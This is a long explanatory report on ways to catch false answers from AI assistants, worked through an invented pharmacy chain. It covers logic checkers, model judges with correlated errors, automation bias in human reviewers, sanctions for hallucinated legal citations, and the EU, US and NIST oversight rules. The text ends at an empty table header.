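Some requirements are precise enough for a program to check by logic. Suppose a leaflet says that adults may take one or two tablets at a time, must wait at least four hours between doses and must not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours. If $h$ is the interval in hours and $d$ the number of tablets per dose, an answer that recommends regular doses around the clock must satisfy

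$$1 \le d \le 2, \qquad h \ge 4, \qquad \frac{24}{h}\,d \le 8$$

The assistant writes, "Take two tablets every four hours." A language model translates this as $d = 2$ and $h = 4$. The dose and the interval are both allowed, but the daily total is 12 tablets, so the program rejects the answer. With $h = 6$, the total would be exactly eight and the answer would pass. These verdicts are certain, given the formulas.

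The proof is certain, but the translation it relies on can be wrong. Suppose the assistant writes, "You needn't wait more than four hours." This means that four hours is always long enough, and it allows a customer to wait only two. If the translator turns it into "wait at least four hours", the program will correctly prove that the wrong sentence complies with the leaflet. The translator could also keep the interval in "Take two tablets every four hours" but drop the dose. A person or model also had to translate the leaflet into rules, and may have left out the different rules for children.

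Ackermann and Emanuilov built a checker of this general kind for their river questions. It extracts each claim as a triple, such as (river, "flows through", state). It then looks for the triple in a knowledge graph, a database of 118,047 such facts, and tests it against rules, for example that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If a claim fails, the system abstains. They report that it never gave a false answer when the graph didn't support an answer, and that every abstention was appropriate. They call this a "necessary and sufficient solution" for fields with structured knowledge.

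The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It assumed that the system extracted every claim perfectly, so it didn't test the step most likely to fail. It also counted an abstention as appropriate if the graph didn't support the claim, so the perfect score mostly shows that the program looked things up correctly. A language model had filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, some of which may be hallucinations. The logical rules caught only half of the claims that violated them.

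For a pharmacy, this approach would still suit a narrow set of questions about doses and intervals. The chain could ask the model to fill in a form with $d$ and $h$, check the form, and generate the reply to the customer from a fixed template. That would remove most of the translation problem but make the answers rather stiff. It wouldn't help with a question such as whether a headache needs a doctor, which nobody knows how to write as a formula.

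### A second model as judge

Most of these methods use a language model to compare meanings, read evidence or translate sentences. Operators can also ask one to judge the whole answer. They give it instructions that state the requirement, along with the customer's question, the assistant's answer and perhaps the leaflet. The judge then returns a verdict that the software can act on.

Some judges do well when they are told what to look for. Monperrus gave five models the biographies from his benchmark and a list of known falsehoods about him. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5% of the falsehoods in the biographies, and about 99% of its flags were right. GPT-4o-mini found 34%, and only a quarter of its flags were right. But the judges could only match text to a list that Monperrus had compiled by hand, so this test doesn't show whether they would detect a falsehood that isn't on the list.

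Without such a list, a judge may accept a falsehood because it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. As judges, models overrated weaker models, especially ones from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

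*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes the same risk for clinical text. A GPT-based judge may give high marks to GPT-written notes whose errors neither model can detect. Judges can also hallucinate, and in studies of diagnosis codes they confused chronic conditions with new ones.

One remedy is to use several judges from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the first sentence in each pair supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. A checker does much the same task when it compares a claim with a leaflet.

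The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges had made their errors independently, the panel should have scored about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independence would predict fewer than one. Kohli summarises this as an effective number of votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

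An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the prediction of 94% already allowed for some pairs being harder than others, and because the effective number of votes was also about two in a test where judges chose the better of two responses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automatic judge and found correlated errors there too.

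Errors that judges share are hard to measure in use, because nobody has marked the answers as right or wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) presents a way to detect some of these errors without knowing the right answers. The method gives each judge a claim and its opposite, such as "The minimum interval is at least four hours" and "The minimum interval is under four hours". Exactly one must be true, so two judges that both accept both statements share an error. If both judges accept the false statement and reject the true one, the method can't distinguish them from judges that are both right.

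After the team corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset. The rest were consistent falsehoods, which semantic entropy also misses. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Half of all claims in those tests were false, so the figure would be far lower for the pharmacy, where 98% of answers are right.

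Their formula shows what a second checker would add. If two checkers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the wrong answers, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, then the share that both miss is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

A checker that misses 20% of wrong answers lets through 40 of the pharmacy's 200. Two such checkers would let through 8 if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between models' written verdicts, and at that correlation the two would let through 16.

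Better accuracy would help more than greater variety. If the chain found two checkers with a correlation of 0.15 instead of 0.25, the pair would let through about 13 wrong answers. If it kept the correlation at 0.25 but halved each checker's miss rate to 10%, the pair would let through 6 or 7. This fits what Gorbett and colleagues found when they paired probes on models from different families. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

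The second checker would also add false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of correct answers and the two seldom flag the same ones, the total could rise from 490 false alarms a day to nearly 980.

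## Human review as a safeguard

The pharmacy chain's checker flags 650 answers a day, of which 160 are wrong. The obvious next step is for pharmacists to read the flagged answers and correct the wrong ones. Many organisations rely on people in this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

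The usual argument is that models make mistakes, professionals know their subject, and so a person in the loop will catch the mistakes. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes this ideal but warns that people aren't always effective and consistent reviewers of AI output. For the argument to work, the reviewer must

1. be able to recognise the error,
2. have information that doesn't come from the model,
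3. have enough time,
4. stay alert when most outputs are right, and
5. have the authority to reject an output and a reason to use it.

### Automation bias and justified trust

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. A pharmacist who approves "two hours" because the assistant wrote it makes what *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a wrong answer because the checker didn't flag it.

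Relying on a machine isn't a bias in itself. If 98% of an AI assistant's answers are right, a pharmacist who approves them all unread will be right 98% of the time, and she could do worse by second-guessing them. Her trust is justified if it matches the assistant's reliability on the kind of question she is reviewing.

A reviewer's wrong approval doesn't prove that she was biased toward the machine's answer, since she might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure, which counts only the cases where someone judged correctly at first and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of older clinical software, in which wrong advice made a wrong judgment 26% more likely.

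People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and co-authors in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Some apparent automation bias may therefore just be the effect of hearing someone else's answer first.

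### Recognising the error

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested 30 American pharmacists on a task similar to the invented chain's. Each pharmacist compared photographs of filled prescription bottles with reference photographs of the right drug, 100 times with AI advice and 100 times without. Half the pharmacists saw only the AI's verdict on whether the pills matched, while the other half also saw its level of certainty. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

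| Drug in the bottle | AI advice | No AI | AI verdict only | AI verdict and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Reject (correct) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong | Accept (mistaken) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right | Accept (correct) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right | Reject (mistaken) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Without AI, the pharmacists missed nearly one in five wrong drugs, even with a picture of the correct drug beside each one. Correct AI advice helped a lot. The harm from a mistaken "accept" is less certain than the harm from false alarms. Each pharmacist saw only two mistaken accepts, which gives 30 decisions per group, so the gap between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions. The finding on false alarms is based on 240 decisions per group.

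Overall, pharmacists were right 91.3% of the time alone and 93% to 94% of the time with either kind of AI, even though the researchers had picked cases that lowered the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79%. An AI tool can improve reviewers' average accuracy while making them less accurate on the cases it gets wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a larger effect among doctors reading a chatbot's advice. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors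 lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases averaged about 28 points.

The doctors could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone.

Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced reviewers too, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and co-authors in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers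 rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

Programmers have an advantage over doctors, since they can run the code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed a visible check, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others misread evidence of the defect. A false dose interval is also a silent defect, because the pharmacist's screen shows no warning.

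### Information from outside the model

A human reviewer adds most by finding errors that the machine missed. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which developers looked for planted problems in code, either from scratch or starting from an automated review. The automated reviews reported 42% of the problems on average, but developers who started from them reported a median of 50%, the same as those who started from scratch.

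If the developers had searched as well as before and independently of the tool, they should have found about half of the 58% that the tool missed, for a total of roughly 71%. Instead they mostly kept what the tool had found and added little. The automated reviews came from an older generation of tools, but the same could happen in the pharmacy, where a reviewer may look only at the sentence that the checker highlighted.

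The best-known failure of this kind is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim in New York in which two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, ChatGPT had generated those too, so the lawyers had relied on the model to check its own output. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

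### Time and alertness

People watching for a signal miss a larger share of its occurrences as it becomes rarer and the watch goes on longer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises this research, along with the related finding that operators check an automated system less as its failure rate drops. When a model makes fewer errors, its reviewers are therefore probably more likely to miss each one.

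This is a reason to doubt the detection rates from most experiments, which plant errors in a quarter to a half of the cases. In Lester and colleagues' study, 24% of the bottles held the wrong drug. The chain's assistant is wrong in 2% of its answers, so a pharmacist reading all of them would see 49 correct answers for every wrong one. The checker raises the share of errors in the reviewer's queue to about 25%, close to the experimental conditions, and its accuracy figures don't show this benefit.

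*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when reviewers have more to review than they have time to read, they keep approving items at the same pace, so the review still seems to work from outside. Some reviewers approve items in batches, and others judge items by something other than their content, such as who submitted them.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in Delaware found three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. One of them, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

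### Authority and incentive

Reviewers who are free to reject an AI's answer may still accept it if rejecting it makes more work for them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people, who checked AI-suggested carbon emission figures against tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to reject them. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants' attitude to AI mattered more than any other characteristic the team measured, and those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

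These were paid online participants with no stake in carbon reporting, and professionals may behave differently. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The four studies without bias had all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Among the nine with bias, those that had also tested experts this way found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many participants in the remaining studies had no reason to review the advice properly.

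The medical trials weaken this reassurance somewhat, since their participants were doctors making diagnoses. But the patients existed only on paper, so a careless doctor would harm nobody. Experiments may therefore exaggerate automation bias, while their high error rates probably make reviewers look more alert than they would be in practice. It is hard to know which distortion is larger without evidence from real work.

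### False citations in court

Lawyers' filings provide some of that evidence. A lawyer who signs a brief has a professional duty to check it, can look up every case it cites, and risks a fine and public embarrassment. In principle, most of the conditions for good review are in place.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material in filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so only the rest can be used to assess review by professionals.

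In an unusually serious case in September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined defence lawyer Stephen Aarons $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him to a disciplinary board. His brief appealing a client's murder conviction and life sentence contained made-up police testimony and witnesses, as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports. Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and expected "a bulletproof summary". He said he had made an honest mistake and hadn't understood how far AI could hallucinate.

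He had the independent information, since the trial record would have shown that the witnesses never testified, and he had the authority to change every word. His review seems to have failed because he didn't believe there was anything to check. A public defender has taken over the appeal.

Opposing lawyers provide a second review and have a strong incentive to find mistakes, but they may be relying on AI too. Amir (2026), in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario*, reports that a judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used AI to argue. If neither side checks what its AI writes, this second review may not happen.

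Cases like Aarons's prove that a duty to check doesn't guarantee a check. They don't show how often lawyers fail. The number of detected cases, $C$, depends on several things that nobody has counted:

$$C = N \times h \times (1-r) \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of filings drafted with AI, $h$ is the share of drafts that contain a hallucination, $r$ is the share of those that the filer corrects in time, and $d$ is the share of the uncorrected drafts that a court notices and writes about. Suppose there were 1,000 flawed drafts and 100 detected cases. If courts detected half of the flawed filings that reached them, then 200 reached them and filers had corrected 80% of the flawed drafts. If courts detected only a tenth, then all 1,000 reached them and filers had corrected none.

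The same gap makes it impossible to tell from the count whether sanctions work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number grew every year despite predictions that sanctions would deter careless filers. But AI use was growing too, so sanctions could have made each user more careful while the total still rose.

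The count has since fallen. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. There were 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. At that pace, the quarter would end with about 200, though courts or readers may still identify more cases. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

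His explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study that found no consistent decline in citation hallucinations across eight generations of ChatGPT models, with GPT-5.1 producing them more often than the best version from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is now old, so later models may well have improved. Courts and bar associations have also been adopting or proposing rules on checking citations. Isolating the effect of sanctions would require comparing similar courts that do and don't punish false citations, and knowing how many AI-assisted filings each receives.

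### 650 flags a day

If a pharmacist spends three minutes on each flagged answer, the chain's 650 flags take 1,950 minutes, or 32.5 hours, every day. That is more than four pharmacists could do in eight-hour shifts without a break. Reviewing all 10,000 answers at this speed would take 500 hours.

If the reviewers catch 70% of the 160 real errors among the flagged answers, they correct 112 and approve 48. They never see another 40 wrong answers that the checker didn't flag, so 88 of the original 200 remain. The share of answers with a false statement falls from 2% to 0.88%, and pharmacists spend about 17 minutes on review for each error corrected.

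The 70% is an assumption. It falls between the 81% that Lester and colleagues' pharmacists managed without AI and the 50% of planted problems that the code reviewers found. The pharmacists' task, comparing two pictures of pills, was easier than judging a paragraph of advice.

| Share of flagged errors that reviewers catch | Corrected | Approved by mistake | Never flagged | Wrong answers remaining |
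|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| 70% | 112 | 48 | 40 | 88 |
| 90% | 144 | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| 100% | 160 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Even perfect reviewers would leave 40 errors, which only a better checker or a second route to review could catch. If the chain employed two pharmacists instead of four, they would have about a minute and a half per flag, and the chain's results would probably worsen to those in the lower rows of the table without the chain noticing.

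The table also assumes that reviewers approve all 490 correct answers in their queue. In Lester and colleagues' study, pharmacists rejected about 14% to 19% of the correct bottles that the AI had wrongly flagged. At that rate, the chain's reviewers would reject 68 to 92 correct answers a day. Most of the affected customers would only face a delay, but a pharmacist who rewrites a correct answer can also introduce a mistake.

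### Review designs that have helped

A reviewer can protect her judgment by committing to an answer before she sees the machine's. The pharmacist would read the customer's question and the leaflet, note "four hours", and only then open the assistant's draft. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance.

It is less clear how deciding before seeing the AI's advice affects accuracy. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, cite one experiment in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when AI advice came second, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better when it came first. The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds, so they ignored good advice as well as bad. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI as either a first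 or a second opinion than with conventional resources. Deciding first probably suits the pharmacy, where the source is short and the answer is often a single number, but it takes longer, and three minutes per flag may not be enough.

Warnings have helped in at least one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average verdict of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the same doctors saw both the general reminder about accuracy and the traffic light, the trial can't separate their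 effects. The traffic light is also an automatic checker, and it will show green when all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

Explanations are a more doubtful remedy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, with or without GPT-4. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Seeing a ranked list of five possible diagnoses did not clearly improve accuracy. When the top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists still followed that diagnosis 80% of the time.

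Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps doctors catch its errors. Their figures support this only weakly. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when they saw the full reasoning, and 30.6% of the time with little or no explanation. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. When the team looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer made a significant difference.

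According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem alone, which may explain such mixed results. A quotation from the leaflet, shown beside the assistant's answer, would make the answer easy to check, but a fluent paragraph about why two hours is safe would not.

The chain could also plant test errors in the queue, as airport security systems do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Known errors would let the chain measure each reviewer's catch rate, which it otherwise couldn't do, instead of assuming it is 70%. They might also keep reviewers alert, but this is less certain. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that catching an AI citing a non-existent article "snapped me out of it", but the interviews did not establish how long that effect lasts. The chain would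 also have to make sure that no planted error reached a customer.

Making rejection easy takes fewer resources. Given Beck and colleagues' results, the pharmacist should be able to send a doubtful answer to a colleague with one click, without having to correct it first.

The choice of what to review matters as well. Systems with nearly equal accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark in which two systems differed by 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its outputs and the other 29.6%.

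The chain might review only flags about doses, drug interactions and children. If these made up 200 of the 650 flags and contained 50 of the real errors, the work would take 10 hours a day instead of 32.5. At a 70% catch rate, the reviewers would correct 35 errors and leave 165, nearly twice as many as before. The chain would be hoping that most of the remaining errors were harmless. That would depend on recognising the dangerous questions in advance, but even a wrong answer about opening hours can be dangerous if the customer is about to run out of insulin.

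## What formal oversight processes require

If the pharmacy chain has its pharmacists review only the flags about doses, drug interactions and children, it accepts 165 wrong answers a day instead of 88. That may be a sensible use of their time, but someone with the authority to accept the extra errors should make that choice knowingly. A formal oversight process is a documented procedure that assigns such decisions to named people and specifies beforehand what evidence they need and what happens if the system fails.

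Such a process has seven parts. The table shows them for one event, the replacement of the model behind the assistant.

| Part | In the pharmacy chain |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer announces a new version of the model |
| Responsible person | The chief pharmacist, or a named deputy |
| Criteria | At most 20 false answers in 1,000, and no universal jailbreak found in 40 hours of expert attack |
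| Evidence | Test results marked by pharmacists who didn't build the assistant |
| Decision | Release, release with limits, or keep the old version |
| Record | The results, the decision, the reasons and a signature |
| Consequence | Engineers can't move customers to the new version without the signature |

If an oversight process doesn't specify what triggers a test, the developer can replace the model without anyone testing the new one. People will also be tempted to look at the results and then decide that they are good enough, unless the process sets the pass criteria in advance.

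"Formal" here refers to the written procedure, not to mathematical proof as in formal verification. A procedure can require a proof, for instance that the program never passes a schedule of more than eight tablets a day, but that proof doesn't make anyone responsible for the assistant. The chief pharmacist takes responsibility by signing, which doesn't prove anything about the assistant's answers.

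Oversight is also narrower than governance, which covers how the chain sets its rules, divides its budget and appoints a chief pharmacist. Compliance means meeting requirements that others set. The chain could comply with every law on AI and still oversee its assistant badly, because few of those laws apply to it.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for banks, distinguishes audit from validation, which tests whether a model performs as expected. Internal auditors assess whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, generally without repeating the validators' tests.

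### Gates and forms

A gate is a point that a system can't pass until somebody approves it. Many organisations have something that looks similar, such as a risk questionnaire that a project manager completes after the launch date is public, but no answer on it would delay the launch.

The chain can find out which of the two it has by asking what result would lead to a "no", who could say it, and whether it would take effect in the software. The bank guidance says that "effective challenge" needs people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. A junior pharmacist whose manager's bonus depends on the launch may have the expertise but neither the independence nor the standing.

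The criteria also have to be able to separate good systems from bad ones, which is partly a matter of sample size. Suppose a share $p$ of the new model's answers are false, and the chain tests $n$ of them and accepts at most $c$ false ones. The probability that the model passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

If a test has 100 answers and allows two false ones, a model that is wrong 4% of the time passes in 23% of tests. If the test has 1,000 answers and allows 20 false ones, the same model passes in fewer than one test in 1,000. A model that is wrong 2% of the time passes the larger test only 56% of the time, so a supplier who wants to pass reliably needs an error rate below the 2% limit. With a 1% error rate, a model passes more than 99% of the time.

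At three minutes an answer, pharmacists would spend 50 hours marking the larger test, and they would have to repeat this for each new version. A chain that can't spare the time may settle for the smaller test, but it should then record that its gate lets through nearly a quarter of models with double the permitted error rate.

### False output

Few of the best-known AI rules bind a company like the pharmacy chain, and none of those described here sets a maximum rate of false answers.

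The most explicit treatment of hallucination is in a voluntary document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the generative AI profile also called AI 600-1. It lists "confabulation" as one of 12 risks. The definition covers false content presented with confidence, output that departs from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the model generated earlier. NIST calls confabulation "a natural result of the way generative models are designed" and warns that invented reasoning and citations can persuade users to trust a wrong answer.

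The profile's suggested actions fall under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. They include comparing output with known correct answers, checking the sources that a model cites, and setting minimum performance levels for a go/no-go decision. Each organisation chooses its own levels. NIST describes the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature, which is a reason to treat the numbers with caution. The profile is from July 2024, but compliance staff were still using it in 2026. In March, for example, the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matched the profile's items to a catalogue of company controls.

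ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is also voluntary. To meet its requirements for a management system, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign roles, assess risks, run internal audits and correct the faults it finds. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets them. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI and doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

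The European Union's AI Act sets binding accuracy requirements only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses and some systems that are, or are part of, regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 15* of the Act requires their providers to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to state in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measured it. The Act does not define "appropriate" and has the Commission encourage the development of benchmarks, but buyers could at least hold a provider to the accuracy it declared.

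The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of such a system to enable the people who supervise it to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Reviewers may or may not be able to do all this in practice. The article specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

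Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and set 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reason is the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Even after these dates, a type of system already lawfully on the market can stay there without meeting the requirements until its design changes significantly. A product built on a language model may lose this exemption when the model is updated, depending on whether a new version counts as a significant design change.

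The same regulation weakened a duty that does apply to ordinary companies. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support it, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The chain could comply by offering a course.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Depending on the risk, the maker may need the FDA's permission before selling it. The FDA sets no general accuracy requirement, so the maker must produce evidence that suits the intended use. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, usually within 30 days, and the FDA can order a recall. These rules may not cover an assistant that only repeats a leaflet, but they are much more likely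 to cover one that tells a particular patient what to take.

### Jailbreaks

NIST's profile treats jailbreaking as one way of obtaining dangerous content. Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't mention jailbreaking by name, but it requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their weaknesses. A customer who jailbreaks the pharmacy assistant is authorised to use it, so this phrase may not cover him, although the article also mentions inputs designed to make a model err. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both this article and Article 55, which applies to the developers of the most advanced models.

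Since August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) has required those developers to test their models adversarially and document the tests, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog, developers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million as of 2 August 2026.

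A developer can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that it meets these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. ALLAI (2025) explains that signatories send the AI Office a report on a model and its risks before putting the model on the market. They also define tiers of risk in advance and are supposed to release a model only if every systemic risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves what is acceptable, but can't relax the standard for convenience when a release is due. The four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and don't include ordinary hallucination.

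The Code has little legal force. According to the July 2026 regulation, following it doesn't create a presumption that a developer has complied with the law. A developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The EU's most direct rule on jailbreak resistance covers only child sexual abuse material and non-consensual, realistic sexual images of identifiable people. Since 2 December 2026, a date that Steptoe confirms, it has been illegal to market a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Authorities judging the safeguards must consider foreseeable ways around them that need no significant technical modification. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them. A provider therefore can't defend a weak filter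 by saying its terms of use forbade anyone to bypass it. The rule sets no pass rate, but safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), California's law SB 53 requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says the law mainly targets companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with at least $10^{26}$ computing operations. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent.

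An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required extensive testing and a way to shut models down, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 requires developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks, but doesn't prescribe the tests. It took effect in January 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). BillTrack50 lists the maximum penalty as $1 million. The law defines catastrophic risk as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a jailbroken pharmacy assistant is very unlikely to qualify.

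### Validation

Banks have the longest experience of formal checks on models. US regulators issued guidance in 2011 that became the basis for similar rules in other countries, and they replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new version recommends that banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents this, they should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. Once the model is in use, banks should compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. These principles also apply to models bought from a vendor who won't reveal the code or data.

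The new guidance excludes generative AI, which a footnote calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the exclusion narrowly and says the general expectations about managing risk still apply to banks' generative AI. The OCC, one of the three agencies involved, announced a plan in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to ask for information about banks' use of AI. The Financial Express reported that by June officials were questioning banks about their use of AI but weren't yet being prescriptive.

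The table compares the instruments.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Numerical limit on errors or jailbreaks | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
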